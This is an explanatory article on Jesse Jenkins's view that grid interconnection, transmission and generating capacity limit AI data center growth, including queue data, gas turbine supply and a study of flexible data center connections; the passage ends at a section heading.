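# Jesse Jenkins on the power grid as a limit on AI computing

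## Who is Jesse Jenkins, and why does he say the grid holds back AI data centers?

Jesse Jenkins is an energy systems engineer and associate professor at Princeton University, where he leads the ZERO Lab, a research group that models power systems and ways to cut their emissions. Many people outside the university know him from Shift Key, a weekly podcast on energy and climate that he hosted with the journalist Robinson Meyer of Heatmap News. In *The Power Grid Just Passed Its Biggest Test in Years*, Meyer and Jenkins (2026) announced on February 13 that Jenkins was stepping back as regular co-host and would return only as an occasional guest host.

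Jenkins argues that the US electric grid is holding back artificial intelligence. AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computer servers, and companies can now build them faster than they can get electricity to them. He blames slow grid connections, scarce transmission (the high-voltage lines and substations that move power over distance) and too little new generating capacity, and he attributes much of the delay to how utilities plan. He made the case at length in March 2026 on the energy podcast Volts, in the episode *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*, when Roberts (2026) interviewed him and Astrid Atkinson, chief executive of the grid software company Camus Energy.

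He also has business interests in the subject. Jenkins left Shift Key to make time for Firma Power, a startup he co-founded to supply data centers with clean electricity. According to Climatebase's *Firma Power*, the firm's software assembles portfolios of renewable plants, storage and backup resources for very large data centers. As of March 2026, he was also an adviser to Emerald AI, whose software lets a data center postpone low-priority computing jobs when the utility needs it to draw less power. Both firms benefit if data centers badly need electricity and if utilities accept the remedies Jenkins recommends. He talks openly about Firma Power, but his figures, especially those on future demand, still need a second source.

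### How much demand he expects

On Volts, Jenkins called the growth in demand "very real" and said it would "most likely" add more than 100 gigawatts to US peak demand by 2030. A gigawatt (GW) is one thousand megawatts (MW). Peak demand, the highest draw of the year, matters more than the average because planners size the grid to meet it. His number covers all growth in demand, including from new factories and electric cars, not just AI. He did not explain on the show how he got it.

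Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story, equates 76 GW with roughly a tenth of current peak demand, which implies a national peak of about 760 GW. By that measure, Jenkins expects the peak to rise by at least 13% in four or five years.

The nearest independent forecast from 2026 comes from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, including northern Virginia. In January PJM lowered its outlook slightly. Stone, in *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, called the cut unexpected because grid operators had been raising their forecasts in previous years. According to Energy Central's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*, PJM now expects a peak of about 160 GW in the summer of 2027, down from 164 GW, and still projects growth of 17% between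 2026 and 2030. That is about 26 or 27 GW in one region. If the rest of the country grew somewhat more slowly than PJM, the national total would be close to Jenkins's figure.

An older national forecast is higher than his. In 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, projected that peak demand could grow by 128 GW as early as 2029. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University Nicholas Institute study that cites this forecast, attributes as much as 65 GW of growth through 2029 to data centers. Jenkins's estimate is therefore not unusual among forecasts. It is less certain that the forecasts are right, because many of the projects behind them exist only as requests to a utility. Atkinson conceded on Volts that not all of the data centers now waiting for a connection will be built.

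Jenkins used to sound calmer. "It's not a crisis," he told a meeting of environmental journalists at Princeton while he was still an assistant professor, as quoted in LowEndBox's *Will the Grid Collapse as Skynet Comes Online?*, an undated repost of a news story. He said data centers could push annual growth in electricity demand to four times its recent average, but that this average was close to zero and the country had managed 2.3% a year from 1980 through 2005. His 2026 estimate works out to 2.5% to 3% a year. He now expects about the pace he once described as a long way off, though the two measures differ slightly because one is for energy used over the year and the other is for peak demand.

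In *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth*, an hour-long episode of Jenkins's podcast from April 2024, Meyer and Jenkins (2024) interviewed Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has long studied the energy use of computing, about why AI might not break the electricity system and about similar scares in the past. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) later disputed headlines about "explosive" growth and pointed out that national demand had not risen rapidly in recent years, though some regions differed. The regional differences matter because Jenkins's argument does not depend on a national boom. A data center connects to the grid in one place, which can run out of capacity while the country as a whole has plenty.

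### A city's worth of demand in one place

The largest new AI data centers are planned at about a gigawatt. Jenkins often says, as a rough comparison, that this is more power than the whole Pittsburgh metropolitan area uses. He says a 50-megawatt data center was considered big five years ago. In April 2026 he told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that AI data centers are "the largest single points of consumption of electricity in history."

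The size of data centers is hard to manage because each one affects much more of the grid than its own substation. Electricity spreads over every path between a power plant and a customer rather than following one chosen route, and more of it flows where the impedance (roughly, the opposition to the current) is lower.

Suppose, for example, that three identical power lines connect towns A, B and C in a triangle, with a power plant at A and a data center at C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it has twice the impedance and carries half as much power. One third of the power goes through B, and two thirds goes straight from A to C. Now suppose that the line from A to B can carry only 200 MW more, while the other two lines have plenty of spare capacity. When the data center draws 600 MW, a third of that fills the A–B line, so the data center can draw no more, even though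 that line does not connect to C.

The same thing happens in real networks, which have thousands of lines. This is what Jenkins means when he says that a very large load reconfigures power flows and causes constraints deeper in the grid. Sudden changes also affect distant parts of the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago after a single data center disconnected from PJM.

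### Two obstacles, and the slower one sets the date

Jenkins says that every data center that wants grid power faces two limits. The lines and substations must be able to carry the power to the site, and the region must have enough generating capacity to supply it when the grid is under the most stress. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a Google-funded study that Jenkins co-wrote, calls these the transmission constraint and the generation constraint.

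The generation constraint comes partly from how grid operators count capacity. A company that supplies a data center usually has to show that it holds enough accredited capacity, which is the amount of power a grid operator counts on from a resource when supply is tight. This is less than the resource's rated output because gas plants break down, coal piles freeze and solar panels produce little in winter. Jenkins said on Shift Key that a supplier might need 180 or even 250 MW of installed capacity to back 100 MW of peak demand. Suppliers used to have enough spare capacity to take on new customers without delay, but PJM no longer has that reserve. In its last capacity auction before the study, the price hit the cap, which Brancucci and colleagues read as a clear sign of tight supply.

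Transmission upgrades and work on new capacity can go on at the same time, so the data center gets full service when the later of the two is finished. Brancucci and colleagues assume that it takes two years to build a data center and run ordinary service to it, five to seven years to complete major transmission upgrades, and about five years to bring new accredited capacity through the queue of power plants waiting to connect. A site that needs all of these waits five to seven years. Adding capacity sooner would not shorten that wait, and removing the transmission delay would cut it only to about five years.

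Jenkins insists on treating transmission constraints and the generation shortage together because either can hold back a site. Brancucci and colleagues examined six possible sites in one PJM utility's territory and found transmission constraints at four of them. The other two had room on the wires, but that did not help them much because all of PJM was short of generation.

### How a utility studies a new load

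A developer normally picks a site and then asks the local utility to connect it. The developer may then wait years while the utility determines whether the grid can handle the new load, according to the Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026). During that time, the utility carries out an interconnection study, a set of calculations on a computer model of its network.

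The engineers add the data center to the model at its full rated draw. They usually don't simulate a whole year. Atkinson, whose company sells software for more detailed studies, said the usual analysis covers one point in time and a couple of contingencies (equipment failures). Planners choose the worst moment, which Roberts and Atkinson called "the peakiest peak." Jenkins added that they then assume something breaks at that moment, such as a big transmission line or a nuclear plant.

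With the model in that state, the engineers check whether any line or substation exceeds its limits. Each line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal and makes the line sag. Voltage must stay within a set range, and a heavy load can lower it. The network must stay within both limits even after a failure. If it doesn't, the utility lists the upgrades needed, and under the traditional approach the data center gets full service only after the utility has built them.

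The failure test often decides whether a data center can connect, as the triangle of towns shows. With all three lines working, the data center at C could draw 600 MW. If the direct line from A to C fails, all the power has to go through B, and the A–B line has room for only 200 MW. A planner who must guarantee service through that failure can promise only 200 MW. A 500 MW data center therefore fails the study, even though the grid could serve it whenever the direct line is working, which may be nearly every hour of the year.

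Utilities plan this way because they have a legal obligation to serve their customers and because, as Jenkins puts it, the industry's tradition is that everybody deserves reliability. He accepts this for ordinary customers, but he objects to utilities applying the same rule to a giant data center as to his own electric car charger or an office park, since the data center could manage without the grid for a few hours and the others mostly could not. "It doesn't make sense to build a whole new transmission line," he told Bloomberg, for the sake of a few hours a year.

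Jenkins himself provides the best evidence for the planners. Discussing the long freeze of early 2026 on Shift Key, he said that damage to transmission lines and, above all, local distribution lines caused the blackouts, while the bulk power supply held up. He estimated that local lines cause 90% or 95% of all the outages people experience. He credited this to the industry's care in guarding against grid-wide failures, since a mistake at that level can black out an entire region, as it did in Texas in 2021. Conservative planning has worked, but it leaves the network partly idle. Atkinson put average use of the grid at perhaps 40% of what it could carry.

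The assumption that data centers draw their full rated power adds more caution. Atkinson said that most data centers also average about 40% of their rating, but she made an exception for sites that train AI models, which run at full power for long stretches. Jenkins said that a site with 800 MW of computers might need 150 to 250 MW for cooling at its peak and less in mild weather, so even a training site has some slack. But that slack is gone on the hottest afternoons, when PJM has its yearly peak.

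These rules are not applied uniformly across the country. Regional grid operators study new power plants under federal oversight, while the local transmission owner, usually a utility, handles new loads. Jenkins points out that each transmission owner has its own procedure. (As of March 2026, FERC was considering a proposal that might move some of this to the federal level.) A solution that satisfies the grid operator may therefore not satisfy the transmission owner, or vice versa. For instance, PJM's capacity market counts customers' promises to cut their demand as capacity, but a transmission owner inside PJM does not have to accept the same promise in place of a new line. Jenkins says some utilities willingly accept such promises, while others trust only a gas plant.

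### How long the wires take

If the study calls for a new transmission line, Brancucci and colleagues, citing the US Department of Energy, say the line will often take 7 to 10 years from the start of planning to carrying power. A new line needs a route, permits and an agreement on who pays. Replacing the wires on an existing line with better ones, called reconductoring, can take as little as two or three years because the towers and land are already there. Utilities are also short of staff and equipment because so many large customers have applied at once.

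The study's team assumed that major upgrades take five to seven years, which falls between these cases. They based that figure on conversations with utilities and developers around the country, and they note that actual projects take 2 to 10 years. The delay might be negligible for a site that needs only reconductoring but could last most of a decade for one that needs a long-distance line that hasn't been built.

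Brancucci and colleagues estimate that the whole process of getting connected takes 3 to 7 years, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the data center. Connection therefore takes about one to five and a half years longer than construction. The seven-year figure is based on a 2024 Bloomberg report about Virginia, an unusually crowded market, so it doesn't describe the typical American site. But Virginia is not the only place with long delays, as S&P Global also finds waits of six years or more in key US markets.

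Developers of 50 MW data centers used to look for places where the grid had spare capacity and they needed only a new substation to connect. Jenkins says those sites are gone, and that most places never had a spare gigawatt. He gives the example of a small rural cooperative with a peak demand of 1.5 GW, where a single customer has now requested 600 MW, equal to 40% of that peak.

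## How quickly can new power plants be added, and can on-site gas fill the gap?

Even if local lines can carry enough power to a data center, someone still has to generate it. The study Jenkins co-wrote assumes that new accredited capacity takes about five years to add. Power plant developers typically spend more than half of that time waiting for an agreement to connect to the grid.

### The queue for new power plants

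The process for connecting a power plant to the grid dates from 2003. It was designed for a system with fewer, larger plants, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025). A developer enters the interconnection queue by filing a request that gives the site, size and type of the proposed plant. The grid operator then models the plant's effect on the network, much as a utility does for a new data center. These studies identify the new equipment the plant needs and assign its cost (Seel, 2025). The developer then decides whether to pay or withdraw.

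Withdrawals cause trouble because neighboring projects often share an upgrade. Suppose three solar farms split the cost of a $90 million substation, at $30 million each. If one developer withdraws, the power flows change and the operator has to run the study again. If the other two projects still need the substation, they owe $45 million each, and one of them may withdraw too, which forces another study. Developers learn what they would pay for upgrades only by applying, so many file requests for more projects than they intend to build. FERC adopted reforms in 2023 to reduce withdrawals and repeated studies, mainly by having operators study projects in groups and by making it more expensive to apply and then drop out.

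A developer who accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement, which is a contract with the transmission provider. The transmission owner can then build the upgrades while the developer builds the plant, for which the developer also needs land, permits, equipment, financing and usually a buyer for the power. In a summary of data that Berkeley Lab released in July 2026, the American Public Power Association reports that developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and that only 13% was running by the end of 2025. More than 40% of capacity drops out even after the developer signs an agreement.

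Projects that do get built have been moving a little faster. The median project that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited 4.8 years since entering the queue, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The wait depends heavily on the region. Projects that reached construction in 2025 had waited an average of 2.9 years in ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, and over seven years in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* (2026).

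The backlog is also shrinking, though partly because developers are withdrawing projects. It fell from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later, still more than twice the national peak demand. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. The table shows what remained, using the American Public Power Association's figures. The last column multiplies the first by the third.

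| | In the queue, end of 2025 | Change during 2025 | Share with a draft or signed agreement | Capacity with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% | 32% | about 247 GW |
| Storage | 749 GW | −16% | 22% | about 165 GW |
| Gas | 253 GW | +86% | 18% | about 46 GW |
| Wind | 220 GW | −19% | 33% | about 73 GW |

The amount of gas in the queue has kept growing since, reaching 305 GW by mid-2026, up 23% in six months, according to Interconnection.fyi. Another snapshot from the same year put gas at 414 GW, close behind solar without batteries at 442 GW (Interconnection.fyi, 2026). But most gas projects are new to the queue, and few have an agreement yet.

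### The repeal of the tax credits

Part of the shift from solar to gas comes from H.R. 1, a budget law Congress passed in July 2025 that ends federal tax credits for renewable power earlier than previously planned. S&P Global (2026) cites the law and the surge in gas proposals as the two main reasons the share of renewables and batteries in the queue fell to 83% by June 2026. Solar projects without batteries shrank the most, by 22% in a year.

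So far the law has sped up construction more than it has reduced it. Developers could keep the credits if they started building by the end of 2025, or by July 2026 with added restrictions on foreign suppliers. *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review*, from the solar trade association SEIA, describes a resulting rush to buy equipment in the second half of 2025. The federal energy statistics agency, EIA (2026), reported that developers planned to add 43.4 GW of large solar plants in 2026, 60% more than in 2025, and 24 GW of batteries, up from a record 15 GW.

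The losses may come later in the decade. Announced contracts to buy clean power fell by 36% in 2025, according to the American Clean Power Association (2026), another trade group. It blames uncertain policy and changing tariffs, and says the drop may be an early warning of fewer new plants toward 2030. The group lobbies for clean power and has reason to emphasize the threat, but developers usually can't borrow the money to build without a buyer, so the drop in contracts probably will lead to fewer new plants.

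For the next few years, solar and batteries will still supply most of the new capacity. Developers planned 6.3 GW of new gas plants for 2026, less than a tenth of the combined total for solar and batteries. The gap is smaller in accredited capacity, because grid operators count on far more of a gas plant's rated output than of a solar farm's. Wind takes the longest of the four to get through the interconnection queue. Enverus found that wind projects reaching construction or operation in 2025 had spent an average of eight years in the queue, compared with 4.9 years for all projects.

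### Jenkins's "hundreds of gigawatts"

Jenkins thinks the plants already in the queue could cover much of the shortage. He told Roberts that "hundreds of gigawatts" of resources under active development could be ready between 2028 and 2030, when data centers will have few other options.

The queue data make this plausible. Solar, storage and wind projects with a draft or signed agreement total about 485 GW. If 40% of that drops out, as has happened in the past, about 290 GW is left. At Jenkins's ratio of 1.8 to 2.5 GW installed for each gigawatt of peak demand, that would meet roughly 115 to 160 GW of peak demand, which is more than the growth he expects by 2030. The estimate is generous because a mostly solar portfolio would need more capacity per gigawatt of demand than this ratio assumes, and some of these projects will open after 2030 or in regions that don't need them.

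For a data center to use this capacity, the transmission owner has to finish the upgrades for each plant before the data center opens. The plants must also be close enough, because grid operators limit how much capacity in one part of a region can count toward needs in another, and a line between the wind farm and the data center may be full when the power is needed most. Together, the plants also have to supply enough power whenever the grid is under stress. Jenkins pointed out that solar might be great on a summer afternoon but is no use on a winter night. As data centers and electric heating change the hours when the grid is under stress, each plant's accredited capacity changes too.

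Someone also has to sign the contracts, and Jenkins said that few companies apart from Google and a handful of others put together such portfolios, because the work is painstaking. Firma Power sells this service, so his claim about the queue also promotes its business.

### Why gas turbines are scarce

Many utilities and data center developers would rather build gas plants, but they cannot get the turbines quickly. On Volts, Jenkins said little about this market except that turbines were getting more expensive and gas prices were rising. Others have explained the shortage in more detail.

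Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. All three have been through booms followed by slumps. On Latitude Media's podcast *Catalyst*, Anthony Brough, a consultant who follows the turbine market, described the boom of 1998 to 2001. Power companies in newly deregulated markets rushed to build, and the energy trader Enron drove up electricity prices, which made new plants look more profitable than they were. Brough reckons at least half of the demand was artificial. When the boom ended, even large utilities had to cancel their orders or resell the turbines. Sales slowly recovered until about 2012 and then fell again. A manufacturer that had built new factories at either peak would soon have had too little work for them.

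The manufacturers also depend on suppliers they don't control. The hot parts of a turbine need nickel alloys and specialized casting from foundries that also supply jet engine makers. Brough put the backlog of aircraft orders at about 40,000, which means at least 80,000 engines. He added that around half of industrial gas turbines go to the oil and gas industry rather than to power companies.

Gas turbine manufacturers were cautious about expanding until recently. In the autumn of 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for producing more than 20 GW a year (Utility Dive, 2025). By August 2026, the company planned to reach 30 GW a year in 2030. An analyst cited in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) thinks it will carry out the plan only if enough future orders become firm. Mitsubishi aims to double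 its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief said this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

The wait for gas turbines has grown. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that the company's backlog had risen by 16 GW in three months, to 116 GW, and that it was taking reservations for 2031. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reported that by late October the backlog had reached 122 GW and the company had sold its first slots for 2032. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need about six years to clear it. Siemens Energy gave a shorter wait of about three years in August, so a buyer's delay depends partly on the manufacturer and model.

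Demand for gas turbines may be slowing slightly. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that GE Vernova signed 11 GW of gas turbine orders and reservations in the third quarter, down from 20 GW in the second quarter but still more than twice the 5 GW it shipped.

Prices have risen along with the backlog. Strazik expects GE Vernova's orders for 2026 to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than those for 2025, counting only the company's equipment. For a complete plant, the host of *Catalyst* recalled an estimate from the power company NextEra of about $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion for a gigawatt, up from $750 per kilowatt a decade earlier. Brough thought the $2,500 figure was a bit high, but he was speaking before the price increases of 2026.

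### Generating power on site

Some developers skip the grid and put gas generators next to their data centers. Jenkins's main example is Colossus, the site near Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. He said xAI brought in more than a dozen temporary gas turbines on flatbed trucks and ran them almost continuously. The company first argued that air pollution rules did not apply because the generators were mobile. Jenkins said the Environmental Protection Agency had rejected that argument but was not enforcing the rules. By March 2026 xAI wanted to install more than 20 permanent generators, and residents had objected strongly at a public meeting in Mississippi, where part of the site lies.

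Jenkins credits this approach with making xAI the first company to reach about a gigawatt of computing for training, and he thinks others copied it for that reason. He cited Halcyon, an energy data company that was tracking 85 GW of planned gas plants across the United States. That total includes ordinary utility plants, but he said a large part of it would be built at data centers, and that this part was growing rapidly in 2026. GE Vernova would need more than four years to make 85 GW of turbines at its current rate, even if it sold none abroad.

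Jenkins told Roberts that he expects few of the projects relying mostly or entirely on their own generators to work out as planned. He sees the rush to build them as a sign of desperation. He said that in 2024 anyone would have told you data centers could not leave the grid because they needed its reliability. Now developers are refurbishing engines from retired aircraft and looking at marine diesels. These machines burn more fuel for the same amount of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant, which also generates power from its exhaust heat. Jenkins also argues that a site relying on its own generators gives up access to all the other plants on the grid. He pointed out that factories once had their own generators too, and that the grid turned out to work much better.

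Most of the practical objections on Volts came from Atkinson, who used to work on reliability at Google. She said an off-grid site needs spare generators in case one fails and has no protection if gas prices jump or deliveries fall short. She also doubted that on-site plants were quick to build. Utilities had told her that "there's no such thing as a fully off-grid data center," because even developers who talk about leaving the grid keep asking about a connection.

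SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on computer chips, expects far more on-site power than Jenkins does. It projects over 40 GW at US data centers by 2028, mostly from gas turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. According to Latitude Media's podcast *Open Circuit*, which discussed the forecast in summer 2026, SemiAnalysis expects about 80 GW of new data center demand over five years. SemiAnalysis calculates that the grid's spare capacity at peak demand will run out nationwide by 2027, so developers will have to supply much of the power themselves.

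Tim Hade, the episode's guest, accepted the 80 GW but called the rest unrealistic. He said an off-grid data center takes at least 36 to 48 months to build, and some of the electrical equipment has a 200-week wait. He thinks the hardest part is the equipment between the generators and the computers, which amounts to a small private grid that too few people know how to build. Any project that opens by 2028 must therefore already be under construction, and Hade said far less than 40 GW was. His own best case was about 10 GW, most of it after 2028. He also complained that SemiAnalysis had left flexible demand for a later report, although it could free up much of the capacity the firm considers missing.

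Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor and the show's co-host, added that the designs keep getting more expensive. Engineers start with gas generators, then find they need 50% more as spares, then batteries to smooth the output, then other devices to protect the batteries. He said that major investors refuse to finance off-grid data centers because nobody has shown that they work. A new gas pipeline can take another five to seven years, and without one a site may not have a guaranteed fuel supply.

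Both men have a stake in the outcome. Hade's employer, Voltus, pays electricity customers to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power, and Shah invests in clean energy. Hade is also partly answering a different claim, because SemiAnalysis counts all on-site power, including generators at data centers with a grid connection, while he mostly talks about sites without one. Jenkins gave the example of a data center with 200 MW of firm grid service and 300 MW of its own gas. SemiAnalysis would count those 300 MW, but the site is connected to the grid and can open in part before its gas plant is ready.

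Even so, 40 GW by 2028 looks very unlikely. Hade counted 18 months to the start of 2028, but even the end of that year was only about 30 months away, which is less than his shortest build time. Turbine supply also makes it unlikely. Data center buyers make up about 20% of GE Vernova's gas customers. If they also get 20% of its output, that is 4 GW a year worldwide, or 8 GW over 2027 and 2028. Other turbine makers and suppliers of engines and fuel cells would have to provide most of the 40 GW.

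Hade said in the summer of 2026 that no off-grid data center of 500 MW or more was operating anywhere in the world. He knew of only one that had ever been built, Colossus, and it has since connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal utility. Developers are still trying to build them. Microsoft's Project Kilby in Texas, for example, calls for 2.7 GW of generators from GE Vernova and Caterpillar, and would run mostly off the grid for several years before connecting. Hade called it a science experiment that might or might not work.

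Shah does expect developers to install a lot of gas generators on site, if only because they have already paid for them. He would like developers to connect to the grid as well and run the generators for just 200 or 300 hours a year, when the grid is short of power.

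## Can data centers connect sooner by using less grid power in a few hours a year?

Jenkins's remedy looks a little like Shah's, in that the data center connects to the grid and uses its own equipment for only a few hours a year. But the data center promises this before it connects, so the utility can serve it without finishing every upgrade first. His main evidence is *Flexible Data Centers*, a December 2025 study that he and his Princeton group wrote with Camus Energy and encoord. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, although Brancucci and colleagues say the analysis and conclusions are their own. Google wants grid power quickly, and Camus and encoord sell the kind of planning software that the study urges utilities to adopt. The utility that supplied the network data is anonymous, so outsiders can't easily rerun the most important part of the work.

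### Splitting the load in two

A flexible grid connection gives the data center firm service for part of its load and conditional firm service for the rest. In most hours, the grid supplies both parts. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the utility tells the data center to reduce its draw, if necessary down to the firm level. The data center then uses batteries or generators, or does less computing. The utility therefore has to guarantee only the firm part through the worst hour of the year.

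In the triangle of towns from earlier, a planner could promise the 500 MW data center 200 MW of firm service right away. The other 300 MW would be conditional, and the data center would have to drop it quickly if the direct line failed. Latitude Media noted that many early flexible tariffs make the customer choose between firm and non-firm service instead of allowing this mix.

That deals with the transmission constraint. For the generation constraint, the study proposes bring-your-own capacity (BYOC). The data center buys accredited capacity directly instead of waiting for its supplier to find it. The capacity can come from new plants, projects already in the queue, or virtual power plants (groups of home batteries, car chargers and similar devices under common control). The data center can also install accredited equipment on site. It has to cover only its firm load this way. No capacity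 backs the conditional load, so the grid operator can cut it when the region runs short.

### What the models found at six sites

The team used three models. Encoord's model simulates the utility's transmission network through all 8,760 hours of a year. It first finds the cheapest way to run the power plants with the new data center on the grid. Then it runs the usual failure test, removing each generator, high-voltage line and transformer in turn. If a removal would violate a grid limit, the model adds that limit as a constraint and runs again. It produces an hourly record of the power the grid could not deliver to the data center.

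REopt, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, uses that record to find the cheapest equipment to fill the gaps. The Princeton group used GenX, which covers all of PJM, to calculate which power plants the region would build by 2030, and at what cost, with and without more data centers.

Brancucci and colleagues placed a 500 MW data center at six substations in the utility's territory, one at a time, and gave the sites animal names to hide where they are. The data center never actually draws 500 MW. Its peak is 435 MW and its average about 400 MW. At two sites, Shark and Snake, the grid could carry all of it. The other four had limits:

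| Site | Firm service | Hours with a cut, per year | Deepest cut | Longest event | Energy missing in that event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours | 247 MWh |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours | 354 MWh |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours | 392 MWh |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours | 2,299 MWh |

The firm level is the 435 MW peak minus the deepest cut. GenX adds about 32 hours of cuts a year at every site, when PJM as a whole would be short of generation. These come in two or three events of up to 16 hours, mostly in extreme weather. The total is 32 to 67 hours a year if the two kinds of shortage never overlap. The team couldn't check whether they overlap, because GenX works by season rather than by hour.

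When Roberts suggested that data centers might cover their own power needs 10 or 20% of the time, Jenkins corrected him and said it was less than 1%. But Atkinson said an agreement might let the utility cut the flexible part of a data center's grid power up to 20% of the time, and a cautious developer has to plan for what the contract permits, even if the forecast is lower.

Six substations in one territory also aren't representative of the whole country. Jenkins accepts that a data center might have to cut its grid use half the time at some locations, "but maybe just don't connect there."

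### Getting the worst site through its worst day

Hare's 35 hours are 0.4% of the year, but almost half of them fall in a single 16-hour event, during which the grid is short by 144 MW on average. The study's table lists 143 MW of four-hour batteries, 60 MW of gas generators and computers that can cut their draw by up to 109 MW for Hare, though the sizes in the text differ slightly. Together these provide 312 MW of relief at the worst moment, when 281 MW is needed.

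The batteries hold 572 MWh, and the generators can produce 960 MWh over the whole event. Reduced computing saves up to 1,090 MWh in the ten hours the study allows per event. The total is about 2,600 MWh, slightly more than Hare needs.

A generation shortage could be harder to handle. Hare has accredited capacity for only 154 MW, so PJM could in principle tell it to cut everything above that. At an average load of 400 MW, Hare would have to cover about 3,900 MWh over 16 hours, about 50% more than its equipment and flexible computing can supply. Brancucci and colleagues say their portfolios meet both kinds of obligation under typical conditions, and that unusually long or severe events could require larger equipment. But Hare would need larger equipment even for an event of the length the study expects, unless PJM asked for a smaller cut. Hare would also have diesel backup generators, but in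 the study it uses them only during outages.

Much of Hare's relief comes from the computers using less power. Customers can pay less for jobs that the data center is allowed to pause. *Shift or curtail* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) cites field experiments in which data centers cut their power use by 10 to 40% for hours. In one test, an operator moved part of a live workload from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, and users noticed almost no delay.

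Cutting power use by 25% for ten hours is still demanding. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a working AI data center made a 25% cut for three hours. Atkinson said Google can move work out of a data center within seconds, while Microsoft and Amazon struggle because they have promised particular servers to their cloud customers. Training a model can usually wait, but answering users' requests usually can't, and the Nicholas Institute cites an estimate that answering them takes 60% of an AI model's yearly energy.

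### Who pays for a gigawatt

In GenX, supplying one more gigawatt of data centers in PJM costs $764 million a year if all of it takes firm service. If 20% of the load takes conditional firm service instead, PJM can build 273 MW less, mostly batteries, and the yearly cost falls by $78 million. The data centers then have to buy 800 MW of accredited capacity, which costs $326 million a year at the model's price of $1,116 per megawatt per day. They also pay $329 million a year for energy. That leaves $31 million, or 4% of the original cost, that the data centers do not cover.

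Only the $78 million is a saving. The rest only changes who pays, and a data center pays for its energy under any arrangement. BYOC matters because PJM pays every supplier in its capacity auction the price of the most expensive offer it needs, so a large new customer raises the price for everyone. If the data center adds as much new supply as firm demand, the price should not change. Brancucci and colleagues acknowledge that regulators could also protect other customers through the rates they set for data centers.

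The $78 million probably overstates the saving to society, because GenX leaves out the cost of the batteries and generators, which the data center pays for. Johnson and colleagues object that the capacity may just move behind the meter and still require the same scarce equipment. The study's results partly support this objection. With 60% conditional firm service, PJM avoids building 963 MW per gigawatt of data centers, but a site like Hare, where the conditional share is 69%, would install about 400 MW of batteries and generators per gigawatt.

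The data center may also pay more than $326 million. The model's capacity price is already four times the 2025–26 auction price and above PJM's cap, which the study assumes PJM will raise. Hare would mostly buy accredited capacity from solar farms, which costs nearly three times the model's price.

### Where "three to five years" comes from

Outlets such as Canary Media repeated the result that a 500 MW data center could connect three to five years sooner. Brancucci and colleagues calculated that figure outside the models, by subtracting the two years they assumed for construction from the five to seven years they assumed for major upgrades. The models show that the data center could run at full power in nearly every hour while it waits for the upgrades.

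The time saved therefore depends on the site. Where reconductoring would add enough line capacity in two or three years, a flexible connection saves at most a year. Shark and Snake need no major upgrades, so all the time they save comes from BYOC, which shortens the wait for new generation from an assumed five years to two.

BYOC is the weaker part of the plan. The study estimates that each data center could buy about 158 MW of accredited capacity off site within two years: 118 MW from solar, 29 MW from virtual power plants and 11 MW from wind. It credits solar with only 6% of its rated output, in line with PJM's forecasts, so the 118 MW requires 2,000 MW of solar farms.

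These purchases are enough to cover Hare's small amount of firm service. Koala has 326 MW of firm service, so it needs another 168 MW, which the study supplies with 202 MW of on-site gas generators. Koala therefore burns more gas than Hare, even though it has fewer transmission problems.

Signing a contract doesn't move a solar farm through the queue any faster, so BYOC saves time only with projects that are already well advanced, and the number of those is limited.

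The team got its estimate by dividing the suitable capacity in PJM's queue among 24 GW of expected data centers (48 of this size) and adjusting for local conditions. If all 48 bought 2,000 MW of solar each, they would need 96 GW by 2030, but the limit on new solar in the study's GenX runs is 32 GW. The first few data centers could therefore follow Hare's plan, but most could not. When the team halved the off-site capacity to 79 MW, even Hare needed accredited equipment on site.

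The credit for each plant can also shrink after the data center opens. In comments that PJM (2026) collected in April, the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities noted that PJM expects the average credit across its resources to fall from 77% to about 67% of rated capacity over nine years. The board warned against letting a data center's plants keep their original credit. If they did, PJM would be counting on capacity that no longer existed, and someone else would have to supply it.

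### When many data centers want the same spare capacity

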